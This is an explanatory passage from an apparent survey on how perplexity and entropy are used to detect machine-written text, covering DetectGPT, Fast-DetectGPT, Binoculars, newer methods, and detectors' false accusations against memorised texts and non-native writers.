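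In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed how much the method of choosing tokens affects the predictability of a model's text. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents, had it continue each for up to 200 tokens using different methods, and scored the continuations with the same model. The last column gives the share of texts that ended in a loop, repeating a phrase at least three times.

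| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Always the likeliest token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling at 95 per cent | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |

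Beam search extends several promising continuations at once and looks for the most probable text overall. It used to be standard in machine translation, where the source text largely determines what the output should say, but it worked badly for open-ended writing. When GPT-2 used beam search to continue a news story about unicorns, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Each repetition of a phrase made the model give the next repetition a higher probability, so loops tended to continue.

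Human text, by contrast, rarely stays highly probable for many tokens in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, a principle they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. But part of the effect doesn't depend on how people communicate, because even text that follows a model's probabilities exactly is far less probable than the most probable text. In the toy example, the most probable text of a hundred tokens is a hundred As, with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A typical sample has a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁷⁵, but there are so many such texts that sampling practically always produces one of them.

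These results come from a 2019 base model, and the loops are far less of a problem in current systems. But temperature and truncation still change the probabilities by the same arithmetic.

### How large is the gap?

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, scored 200 samples with GPT-2 and found an average perplexity of 40.0 ± 19.3 for human text and 30.2 ± 12.2 for machine text. The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but they are almost certainly standard deviations, which measure how much individual texts vary. If they were standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, the standard deviations would have to be about ten or more times these figures. That is implausible, especially for the compression ratios, which the same table reports in the same form.

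The two groups overlap widely because their standard deviations are so large. If perplexities in both groups followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true, a random human text would have a higher perplexity than a random machine text about two times in three. Most of the machine text in the source collection came from Bloomz, an early instruction-trained model, so the averages may not hold for newer models.

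The gap is much larger when the model that wrote the text also scores it. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 open models the beginnings of professional short stories, some from the *New Yorker*. Each model wrote the next sentence at a temperature of 1, without truncation, and then scored both its own sentence and the author's. The author's sentence typically had 2.76 to 8.82 times the perplexity of the model's, depending on the model and the stories, which is a difference of about 1.5 to 3.1 bits per token. The GPT-2 averages from Creanga and Dinu differ by only about 0.4 bits.

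Some of the difference is expected when a model scores its own text. If GPT-2 scores another model's text, the divergence between the two models raises the perplexity of the machine text and narrows the gap with human writing. A model that scores its own sample has no such divergence. Sui acknowledges that self-scoring favours the model and treats the perplexity ratios as descriptive. The paper's main evidence is that the story so far helped more in predicting the next sentence when a model wrote that sentence than when a human did.

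Post-training usually widened the gap. For Gemma 3 4B, the ratio on *New Yorker* stories rose from 3.90 to 8.82, while for Mistral Small it barely changed. The gap also appeared outside fiction. In a separate test of eight post-trained models, the typical ratio was 5.9 for news, 6.0 for essays and 6.6 for creative writing.

The base models' ratios, which ran from 2.79 to 4.07, are harder to explain. Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves these models' probabilities unchanged, and Scheibner and colleagues found base models to be about as uncertain as human web text warranted. Literary fiction may resemble their training data less than web text does. The method may also contribute, because Sui could see only the 20 most likely tokens at each position and had to estimate the probability of any other word an author chose. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its exact size.

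#### Predictable but varied

A text can have low perplexity and still use a varied vocabulary. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) reports that machine texts had 6.5 per cent lower mean surprisal than human ones, yet used rarer words and scored 32 per cent higher on a measure of vocabulary diversity. A rare word can be easy to predict from the words before it.

Machine writing may vary more within a text than between texts. When three recent models rewrote 300 personal stories for van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026), the stories' vocabulary became more varied, but their styles became more alike. In the collections compared in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), human writers used a wider range of words and phrases than models did. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine texts and 870 times in the human ones. A reader who sees only one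 page can't notice this kind of repetition, because a model can avoid repeating phrases on that page and still use the same ones on thousands of others.

Results from file compression are mixed. The program gzip compresses a text by finding strings that repeat within it, and uses no prior information about English. Creanga and Dinu found that it shrank human texts to 54.1 per cent of their original size and machine texts to 58.7 per cent, so the machine texts were less repetitive by this measure, though GPT-2 predicted them better. But *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine continuations of the same passages, all between 466 and 489 words long, and found that the machine text compressed better on average.

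Length may explain part of the disagreement. A short text gives gzip fewer chances to find repeats, so Hadad and colleagues matched lengths. Creanga and Dinu don't report matching lengths, and their machine texts were probably shorter, averaging about 50 verbs compared with 62 in the human texts. Hadad and colleagues also found that the difference grew with length, because machine text became steadily more compressible after about 20 sentences while human text stayed the same.

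#### Entropy without a scoring model

All the perplexities above depend on the language model used to compute them. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) instead estimates entropy directly from how often short sequences appear. It compares a collection of American English with essays by eighteen models on over a thousand subjects, such as countries, mammals and varieties of apple.

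| Text | Estimated entropy rate |
|---|---|
| Spoken English | 1.255 |
| Written English | 0.716 |
| Model output, temperatures up to 1 | 0.618 |
| Model output, temperatures up to 1.5 | 0.574 |

The result points in the same direction as the others but is weak evidence. The calculation extrapolated from contexts of at most six symbols, and Scharringhausen notes that there was too little data even for these. At a temperature of 1.5 the estimates were negative, which is impossible for entropy. The stated unit, bits per word, is doubtful because the paper's discussion of sample size assumes an alphabet of about 45 characters, and 0.7 bits would be far too low for an English word. The texts also aren't well matched, since essays that many models write in answer to the same prompts are bound to resemble each other more than the texts in a broad collection of speech and writing do. Temperature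 had little effect between 0.3 and 1, but this may only be because six symbols are too few to show it.

### When the gap closes or reverses

Sampling settings can remove the gap. In the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, nucleus sampling at 95 per cent gave text with nearly the same perplexity as human writing, while plain sampling gave 22.73, almost twice the human figure. GPT-2 gave a little probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and together these came up often enough to disrupt the text. After one odd word, the model had to continue from a context unlike anything people write. Sui's models, also with plain sampling, produced text *more* predictable than the human original. Plain sampling can therefore give text that is more or less predictable than human writing, but a high enough temperature will make almost any model's output less predictable than ordinary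 prose.

An unusual request can also raise the perplexity of machine text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, trained models to bring a given subject into whatever they wrote. Asked to describe a sound, a model whose subject was socks wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Such texts were perfectly fluent but tended to have higher perplexity because of their elaborate style.

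Whether machine writing is more predictable also depends on the setting. Hadad and colleagues compared posts from Reddit with posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found the machine posts slightly less compressible than the human ones over much of the range of lengths. They suggest that the posts were too short for regularities to build up, and that prompts for casual conversation may have led the agents to write less regularly.

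The predictability of human writing varies just as much. If a human writer of the toy language used A 80 per cent of the time and B the rest, the text would have a perplexity of 2.30, which is lower than that of the model's own output at a temperature of 1, or even 0.5. In real genres, fixed wording and a fixed order of contents also lower perplexity, so a formulaic human text can easily be more predictable than a model's short story. Genre made a large difference in the material Creanga and Dinu used, where a perplexity-based score separated human from machine text no better than guessing on Wikipedia articles, with an AUROC of 0.497, but reached 0.755 on scientific abstracts.

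Low perplexity isn't a sign of good writing either. One method tested by Macocco and colleagues pushes a model towards a subject by altering its internal calculations as it writes. With carrots as the subject, it made a model repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. After a few repetitions, a scoring model can predict such text almost perfectly. Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency as judged by another language model. Fluency had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of different words in each text, which falls when a text repeats.

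Higher perplexity is a very weak sign of quality. Sui scored sentences with an automatic judge trained on experts' preferences. Less predictable sentences tended to score better, with average rank correlations of 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for generated ones.

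## How do detectors turn perplexity and entropy into a judgement about authorship?

A detector scores a text and compares the score with a threshold. Zero-shot detectors calculate the score from a language model's probabilities, whereas trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text, but the two overlap so much that perplexity alone is inconclusive for many texts. Most zero-shot methods since 2019 are designed to correct perplexity for factors that have little to do with the author, such as an unusual subject or the number of words that could reasonably come next.

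### Measuring a detector

The false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector flags as machine-written, and the true positive rate is the share of machine texts that it flags. Moving the threshold changes both. Suppose a detector has to distinguish ten-token texts generated by the toy model at a temperature of 1 from ten-token texts by a human who uses A, B, C and D equally often. If it flags every text with a perplexity below 4, it catches 78 per cent of the machine texts but also flags 13 per cent of the human ones. If it flags only texts with a perplexity of 2.83 or less, the false positive rate drops to 0.5 per cent and the true positive rate to 23 per cent. Longer texts are much easier to tell apart. At 100 tokens, a threshold of 4 catches more than 99 per cent of the machine texts and flags only about 0.1 per cent of the human ones.

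AUROC measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. For the ten-token toy texts, it is about 0.91.

A detector with a high AUROC can still catch few machine texts at a strict threshold, and people need a strict threshold if a false accusation would do serious harm. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024), a detector based on perplexity under a LLaMA model had an AUROC of 0.99 on a set of essays by students and by ChatGPT. At a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, it caught only 42 per cent of ChatGPT's essays. The paper's own method, using models from the same family, caught 99 per cent at that rate.

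### Perplexity, ranks and burstiness

The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the equivalent score, average log-probability, on text from five open models, with each model scoring its own output. On news articles, the AUROC was 0.86 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 0.77 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

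An early alternative was to look at each word's rank in the model's predictions. If fifty words would fit equally well at one point in a text, each has a probability of only 2 per cent, but all of them are among the model's top fifty choices. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built *GLTR*, a tool that colours each word by rank: green for the top ten, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000, and purple for anything lower. They assumed that text generators sample mainly from the top of the distribution. For instance, a program that samples only from the 40 most likely tokens can never produce a red or purple word if the same model does the colouring with the same context.

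"GLTR: Statistical Detection and Visualization of Generated Text" tests a tool that colours each word by how highly a language model ranks it, using 50 texts from each of six sources. The machine texts came from GPT-2 with two different sampling settings and from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for writing up sports results and elections. The human texts came from children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. A simple classifier that used the share of words in each colour had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability. Words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions appeared about 2.4 times as often in the human texts as in the machine texts.

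Gehrmann and colleagues tested the tool, which was meant to help readers, on 35 students. The students judged 54.2 per cent of texts correctly without the colours and 72.3 per cent with them. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60 per cent. The round with colours always came second, after a short tutorial, so some of the improvement may be due to the tutorial or to practice.

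GPTZero, an early commercial detector of ChatGPT text, popularised another signal, the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence, which its developers called burstiness. The idea is that people mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, while a model's sentences vary less. If a text's three sentences have perplexities of 8, 60 and 15, the standard deviation is 23. If they have perplexities of 18, 20 and 22, it is only 1.6, although the averages are closer, at 28 and 20. Short sentences make the measure noisy, because one token with 10 extra bits of surprisal doubles the perplexity of a ten-token sentence.

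*Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023) compared human text with the output of 15 models and reports no significant difference in either perplexity or burstiness. The perplexity result is plausible, since the GPT-4 comparison gave averages of 38.1 for human text and 35.5 for machine text, with standard deviations above 80. The burstiness result is doubtful. Human text averaged −0.40 and GPT-4's text 0.39, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.34, so the averages were more than two standard deviations apart. A difference that large should be highly significant in any reasonable sample, yet the reported p-value is 0.50. GPT-4's text also had the higher burstiness, whereas GPTZero's approach relies on human text having more.

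### The capybara problem

A detector usually has only the text, not the request that produced it. Hans and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The word "capybara" in the reply is easy to predict for a model given the request, but hard to predict for a scoring model given only the reply.

Suppose "capybara" has a probability of one half with the request and 1 in 100,000 without it. Without the request, its surprisal rises from 1 bit to 16.6, which alone raises the perplexity of a 100-token reply by 11 per cent. "Astrophysics" and the rest of the odd subject matter raise it further. Falcon, the model Hans and colleagues used for scoring, gave the paragraph a log-perplexity of 2.20 nats, or a perplexity of about 9, well above the average for both the human and the machine texts in their data. A perplexity threshold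 would therefore have attributed it to a person. Human text can also have low perplexity. Almost any writer will continue the prompt "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6", so the low perplexity of that continuation is no evidence of who wrote it.

Gehrmann and colleagues warned in 2019 that a hidden prompt changes the distribution, though in their first informal trials the effect seemed to fade quickly as the text went on.

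In *DMAP*, Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026) argue that what a token's probability means depends on how many reasonable options there were. A low probability is therefore more informative after "Once upon a" than at the start of a paragraph.

In statistical terms, a perplexity threshold leaves out half of the comparison. According to *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), the best possible test of authorship uses a likelihood ratio:

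likelihood ratio = P(text | machine) / P(text | human)

A perplexity score uses a substitute for the numerator of this fraction and ignores the denominator. In the toy language, this does no harm if the human uses all four tokens equally often, because the denominator is then the same for every text of a given length. But if the human writes A four times in five and B otherwise, their text has a perplexity of 2.30, and a threshold of 4 wrongly flags it as the toy model's. The likelihood ratio gives the right answer. Each A is evidence for the human, who uses it more often than the model does (0.8 compared with 0.5). Each B is weaker evidence for the model, and on average the evidence favours the human by 0.48 bits per token.

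Nobody has an accurate model of the particular person who may have written a text, so detectors can't compute this ratio directly. The methods from 2023 and 2024 instead estimate how predictable the text would be if a machine had written it in the same circumstances, and compare its actual predictability with that estimate.

### DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself:

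1. The program hides random two-word stretches of the text until it has hidden 15 per cent of the words.
2. T5, a model trained to fill gaps, supplies new words. The program repeats this to get around a hundred altered versions.
3. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every altered version. The score is the original's log-probability minus the average for the altered versions, divided by their standard deviation.

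Mitchell and colleagues describe machine text as lying near a local peak of the model's probability. They expected changes to machine text to lower its probability, and changes to human text to raise its probability about as often as they lower it.

In the toy language, suppose the gap-filling model picks all four tokens equally often, so that each new token has an average surprisal of 2.25 bits. The toy model's own tokens average 1.75 bits, so replacing one raises the text's total surprisal by 0.5 bits on average. The human's tokens already average 2.25 bits, so replacing one leaves the total unchanged on average. Replacing 15 tokens in a 100-token text therefore adds an average of 7.5 bits to the machine text and none to the human text.

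Comparing a text with altered versions of itself partly solves the problem of unknown prompts, because most of the odd words remain after the changes and lower the probability of both the original and the altered text. But DetectGPT still wrongly classed the capybara paragraph as human, because its score of 0.14 was just under the threshold of 0.17.

Here are the AUROCs that Mitchell and colleagues report, averaged over the five open models:

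| Score | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Average log rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Average entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Entropy alone is almost useless as a detector. On stories it did worse than guessing, which means its relationship with authorship was the opposite of what was expected.

In these tests the model that wrote the text also scored it. People checking a text rarely know which model to suspect, and often can't run the model even if they do. DetectGPT is also slow, since the scoring model has to read every altered version from the beginning.

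Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the need for altered versions. When a model reads a text, it already gives a probability to every alternative token at every position. The program can therefore compare each actual token with all the others that could have stood there, while leaving the preceding text as it is. *Glimpse* (2024) has a small example. After the word "President", a model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. If the text continues with "Joe", the surprisal is 1.4 bits, and if it continues with "Donald", it is 3.2 bits. Fast-DetectGPT compares this value with the average over all possible next words, which is the entropy. (*Glimpse* itself adapts the method to closed models by estimating the part of the distribution that their interfaces hide.)

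If one model does all the scoring, the result is:

score = (total entropy − total surprisal) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is how much total surprisal would typically vary if the model drew a new token at every position. A positive score means the text is more predictable than expected from the model's own probabilities.

The numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score combines two older scores, log-probability and entropy. On text from the five open models, log-probability alone had an average AUROC of 0.868 and entropy alone had 0.505, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.989 and DetectGPT 0.955. Bao and colleagues had not expected such a simple combination to do so well. It probably works because entropy, which contains almost no information about the author, contains a good deal about how hard each position was to predict, which a plain perplexity threshold does not account for.

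Fast-DetectGPT's gain over DetectGPT was larger for ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose text other models had to score. The AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.934. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Fast-DetectGPT detected 80 per cent of ChatGPT's texts. It took about 4 minutes to run a test that took DetectGPT 22 hours.

### Binoculars

Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, also divides the surprise a text caused by the surprise one should expect, but it uses two related models. In their main version these are Falcon-7B, a base model, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, its post-trained version:

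Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text / cross-entropy between the models

The numerator, log-perplexity, is the mean surprisal of the text's actual tokens under the post-trained model. The denominator is the mean surprisal expected under the same model if the base model chose each next token, given the text so far. Hans and colleagues call this cross-perplexity, although it is a logarithm. The two models must use the same tokeniser because the calculation compares their predictions token by token.

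A score below 0.901 indicates that a machine wrote the text. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, so its cross-entropy must have been about 3.0 nats. The paragraph was unusual, but at most points in it the models' probabilities allowed for even more surprising words than the ones GPT-4 used.

The table applies the newer scores to the toy texts. It uses one model in both Binoculars roles, so the cross-entropy is the model's ordinary entropy of 1.75 bits. For Fast-DetectGPT, the standard deviation of the total surprisal is 0.83 bits for one token and 0.83 × √n bits for n tokens.

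| Source of the toy text | Bits per token | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT, 10 tokens | Fast-DetectGPT, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 2.25 | 1.29 | −1.9 | −6.0 |
| Temperature 2 | 2 | 1.14 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Nucleus sampling at 75 per cent | 1.33 | 0.76 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The human text's average Fast-DetectGPT score goes from −1.9 at 10 tokens to −6.0 at 100 because the gap between entropy and surprisal grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. A threshold chosen on long texts is therefore unsuitable for short ones. The average Binoculars score does not depend on length, but individual scores vary more when the text is short. Hans and colleagues found that detection improved as documents got longer.

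When the same model writes and scores a text with the same context, text sampled at a temperature of 1 averages exactly 0 on Bao and colleagues' score and 1.00 on Binoculars, for real models as well as the toy one. Yet Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scored around 3 and human text around 0. The machine score suggests that the programs that generated their test texts had cut off unlikely tokens. The human texts were about as surprising as the models' own probabilities implied, which fits Scheibner and colleagues' finding that most of the base models they tested match human web text in this way. Human texts also average about 1 on Binoculars. The human writer in the toy example scores further from the machine because the toy model predicts that writer badly.

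Detectors that use these scores mostly look for machine text that is more predictable than the scoring model's distribution implies, rather than for human text that is unusually surprising. Low sampling temperatures, truncation and post-training all make machine text more predictable.

This may also be why using two different models helps. The toy model at a temperature of 0.5 can stand in for a post-trained model, and the ordinary toy model for its base. Text that the sharper model generates then scores 0.61 instead of 0.78, and the human text scores 1.51 instead of 1.29. When Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B in both roles, the results were competitive but not as good as with two different models.

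Their headline result is that Binoculars caught over 90 per cent of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. These are the true positive rates at that level, with the Falcon models:

| Test set | Perplexity alone | Cross-entropy alone | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 65% | 4% | 95% |
| Creative writing | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Student essays | 78% | 25% | 98% |

Plain perplexity did better on these datasets than its reputation suggests, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Prompts as odd as the capybara one were presumably rare in them, and Binoculars outperforms plain perplexity mainly when false positives must be extremely rare.

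The figure of 0.01 per cent is more precise than the data allow. The news set had 2,500 human texts, so a single false positive would be 0.04 per cent. The result means that the detector could catch 95 per cent of the machine articles without flagging any of the human ones. Zero errors in 2,500 texts is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.12 per cent.

Hans and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.901 to maximise overall accuracy on their reference texts. Their headline result is a true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, and it uses whatever threshold gives that false positive rate on the test set. Applying 0.901 to other texts does not guarantee a 0.01 per cent false positive rate.

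In other tests, asking a Llama 2 model to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by about 1 percentage point. Binoculars wrongly flagged three of eleven famous texts but almost no essays by non-native English speakers. Results for GPT-4 were inconsistent. With the global threshold, Binoculars caught 90 per cent of GPT-4 replies in Open Orca, a public collection. In March 2024, Hans and colleagues had GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro each write 129 new replies to prompts from the same collection. Binoculars missed 58 per cent of GPT-4's replies but only 3 per cent of Gemini's. All these models are now old, and the scores reflect how well the method worked at the time.

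### Methods from 2026

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) argue that language models keep neighbouring sentences closely connected, so shuffling should disrupt machine text more than human text. Their detector, Luminol-AIDetect, therefore measures how much a text's perplexity rises after shuffling. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if there is only one sentence, and keeps the paragraphs in order. A small open model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, computes the perplexity before and after. The detector combines the two figures in several ways, such as their sum, difference and ratio. It then classifies each result as more typical of human or machine text, and takes a majority vote.

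They tested it on RAID, a benchmark with eight kinds of writing and eleven text generators, and on MULTITuDE, which has news articles in 18 languages. Missed machine texts are those that the detector classed as human:

| Detector | RAID, false positives | RAID, missed machine texts | MULTITuDE, missed machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% | 8.7% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% | 82.3% |
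| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% | 58.0% |

La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot, but they used labelled human and GPT-3 texts from the same eight kinds of writing to set the values it treats as typical. They also tuned its settings separately to minimise false positives and to minimise missed texts, so its two RAID figures may come from different versions of the detector.

A bigger problem is the layout of the texts. Every human text in RAID is a single paragraph, while the machine texts have several. The shuffling program therefore rearranges whole sentences in nearly all the human texts but often scrambles the words of the machine texts, which does far more damage. The last two columns give the median factor by which shuffling raised perplexity:

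| Kind of writing | Paragraphs per machine text | Machine text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 2.4 | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Reddit posts | 3.6 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reviews | 3.6 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Books | 4.2 | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| Wikipedia | 6.3 | 1.44 | 1.23 |
| News | 9.7 | 11.05 | 1.27 |
| Recipes | 15.2 | 4.33 | 1.34 |
| Poetry | 18.6 | 14.23 | 1.09 |

The effect is large only where machine texts have many paragraphs. On abstracts, where the layouts are most alike, there is no difference, and Luminol-AIDetect had its worst result, missing 15.3 per cent of the machine texts. It still worked fairly well there because it also uses the sum of the two perplexities, and the original human abstracts averaged a perplexity of 11.7, compared with 4.8 for the machine ones. Much of its success on RAID may therefore come from paragraph breaks and ordinary perplexity. A fair test would remove all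 the paragraph breaks first.

#### Telescope Perplexity

Nassif and Cooper, in *Telescope*, use the probability that a token will immediately repeat. After "The cat sat on the", for example, the question is how probable a second "the" would be. Telescope Perplexity is the mean surprisal of these imagined repeats:

Telescope Perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ)

The score in *Telescope* is called a perplexity but leaves out the exponential. A *high* value counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text. *Telescope* attributes this to a strong tendency to avoid repeating tokens, which models develop very early in training and never lose, so text written by one model triggers the same tendency in another. In two series of saved checkpoints, the score did rise sharply early in training and then level off.

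Nassif and Cooper tested it on 15 sets of texts, using 12 open models of 135 million to 9 billion parameters for scoring. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over the scoring models:

| Test set | Telescope | Perplexity | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, creative writing | 0.993 | 0.923 | 0.913 |
| Claude, creative writing | 0.966 | 0.893 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o mini, non-native English | 0.9998 | 0.825 | 0.796 |
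| Claude, news | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.893 |
| ChatGPT, news | 0.905 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| ChatGPT, essays | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.884 |
| DeepSeek V3, essays | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.992 |

On 7 of the 15 sets, Telescope Perplexity had the best AUROC of the five methods tested, but plain perplexity beat it on another 7. The averages are also unfair to methods that depend on a good choice of models. Binoculars reached only 0.884 on ChatGPT's essays here, whereas Hans and colleagues, using their Falcon pair, reported 1.00 for essays by students and ChatGPT. When Nassif and Cooper set the threshold using other data, Telescope's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught, ranged from 0.69 on Claude's news articles to 0.96 on GPT-4o's creative writing. They name poetry and some news as weak points.

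Telescope's score seems to capture something that perplexity misses. When the scoring model was given only one token of context, Telescope's AUROC on HC3, a set of human and ChatGPT answers, fell from 0.995 to 0.897, while perplexity's fell from 0.991 to 0.761. Much of the signal must therefore lie in individual tokens rather than in how the text develops.

#### Character distributions

*Beyond Perplexity* uses letter frequencies instead of token probabilities. It argues that models trained on a broad mixture of text produce letter frequencies close to those of the language as a whole, while people writing about a field such as medicine or finance produce frequencies typical of that field. Its Letter Distribution Score measures this difference. The test data extend HC3 to 642,274 samples, covering four models, five fields, three temperatures and three ways of disguising machine text.

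The letter score's correlation with perplexity-based methods was only 0.08 to 0.13, so it isn't just perplexity in another form. Random numbers would also have a low correlation, but adding the letter score improved Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and *DNA-DetectLLM* (2025), especially on specialised subjects, which is better evidence that the score is useful. *DNA-DetectLLM* measures how much a text must be changed to make every token the most likely choice. In the toy language, A B A D needs two changes, which reduce its surprisal by 1 and 2 bits. The combined detectors use a classifier trained on labelled texts, so they are no longer zero-shot.

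*Beyond Perplexity* also claims that there is a limit to how well perplexity methods can work, because developers train models towards human-like probabilities. That is hard to reconcile with Sui's measurements, in which post-training usually made a model's own sentences even more predictable relative to human ones. The letter score may instead be useful because it needs no scoring model and so doesn't depend on how well one model predicts another.

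## When do these signals get the author wrong?

Detectors that rely on perplexity sometimes flag text that a person wrote, which becomes a false accusation if anyone acts on it. Anything that makes human writing more predictable tends to cause this mistake. Detectors also miss some text that a machine wrote, which tends to happen when something has made that text less predictable.

### Memorised texts

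In April 2023, a screenshot spread online showing that GPTZero had labeled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". According to Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023), the rival detector ZeroGPT made the same mistake, OpenAI's classifier gave an unclear result, and passages from the Bible were also wrongly flagged as AI-written. GPTZero's creator, Edward Tian, explained that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of many models, so they learn to produce similar text.

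Binoculars divides a text's surprisal by the expected surprisal, but this doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model has memorised a passage and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.9, with the rest spread evenly over ten other tokens. Each actual token has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, while the expected surprisal (the entropy) is 0.80 bits. If the same model supplies both values, the Binoculars score is 0.19, far below the value of about 1 that is typical of human text. The score is low because every token in the passage is the model's most likely one, as in text generated at a very low temperature.

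Hans and colleagues found the effect in their own detector, Binoculars. The Constitution scored 0.76, well under the threshold of 0.901 below which Binoculars labels a text as machine-written, and close to the 0.73 of GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara. It scored lowest of the eleven famous texts they tried, three of which fell below the threshold. They reply that Binoculars estimates how likely a similar language model is to produce a text, and a model is likely to produce a text it has memorised. They add that flagging such text could be useful for catching plagiarism, but not for removing machine writing from a training collection.

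The reply describes the score fairly, but it is also an admission that the score doesn't identify the author. People whose documents reuse familiar wording at length, such as a student who quotes scripture or a lawyer who copies standard clauses, could be wrongly accused of using ChatGPT.

### Non-native writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) report the best-known evidence of false accusations in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5.19 per cent of the American ones as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.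 Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary made the TOEFL essays easy to predict. To test this, they had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays and simplify it in the American ones:

| Essays | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, with richer vocabulary | 61.22% | 11.77% |
| American, with simpler vocabulary | 5.19% | 56.65% |

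Perplexity rose in the enriched essays and fell in the simplified ones, as expected. The TOEFL half of the experiment is more convincing than the American half. ChatGPT had rewritten the American essays, so a detector that flagged them was not clearly wrong. In the TOEFL half, ChatGPT's edits made the essays look *less* machine-written.

The two groups of writers also differed in age and task. Liang and colleagues therefore compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after controlling for review ratings, but the evidence was only moderately strong (p = 0.033). Liang and colleagues also warn that their samples were small and that most of the detectors used GPT-2.

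Other experiments found gaps of a similar size. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review focused on medical students, reports that the median false positive rate across six of these experiments was 55.7 per cent for non-native writers and 3.2 per cent for native ones.

#### The case for Binoculars

Hans and colleagues got a very different result with Binoculars. They scored essays that learners had posted on EssayForum, a website for improving academic English, and versions of the same essays with corrected grammar. Binoculars correctly identified 99.67 per cent of the essays in each set as written by people, a false positive rate of 0.33 per cent.

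The test shows that Binoculars isn't sensitive to grammatical mistakes, but Liang and colleagues blamed vocabulary, which correcting grammar mostly doesn't change. Learners who post drafts on a forum may also write differently from people taking a timed exam. Running Binoculars on the TOEFL essays would give a direct comparison.

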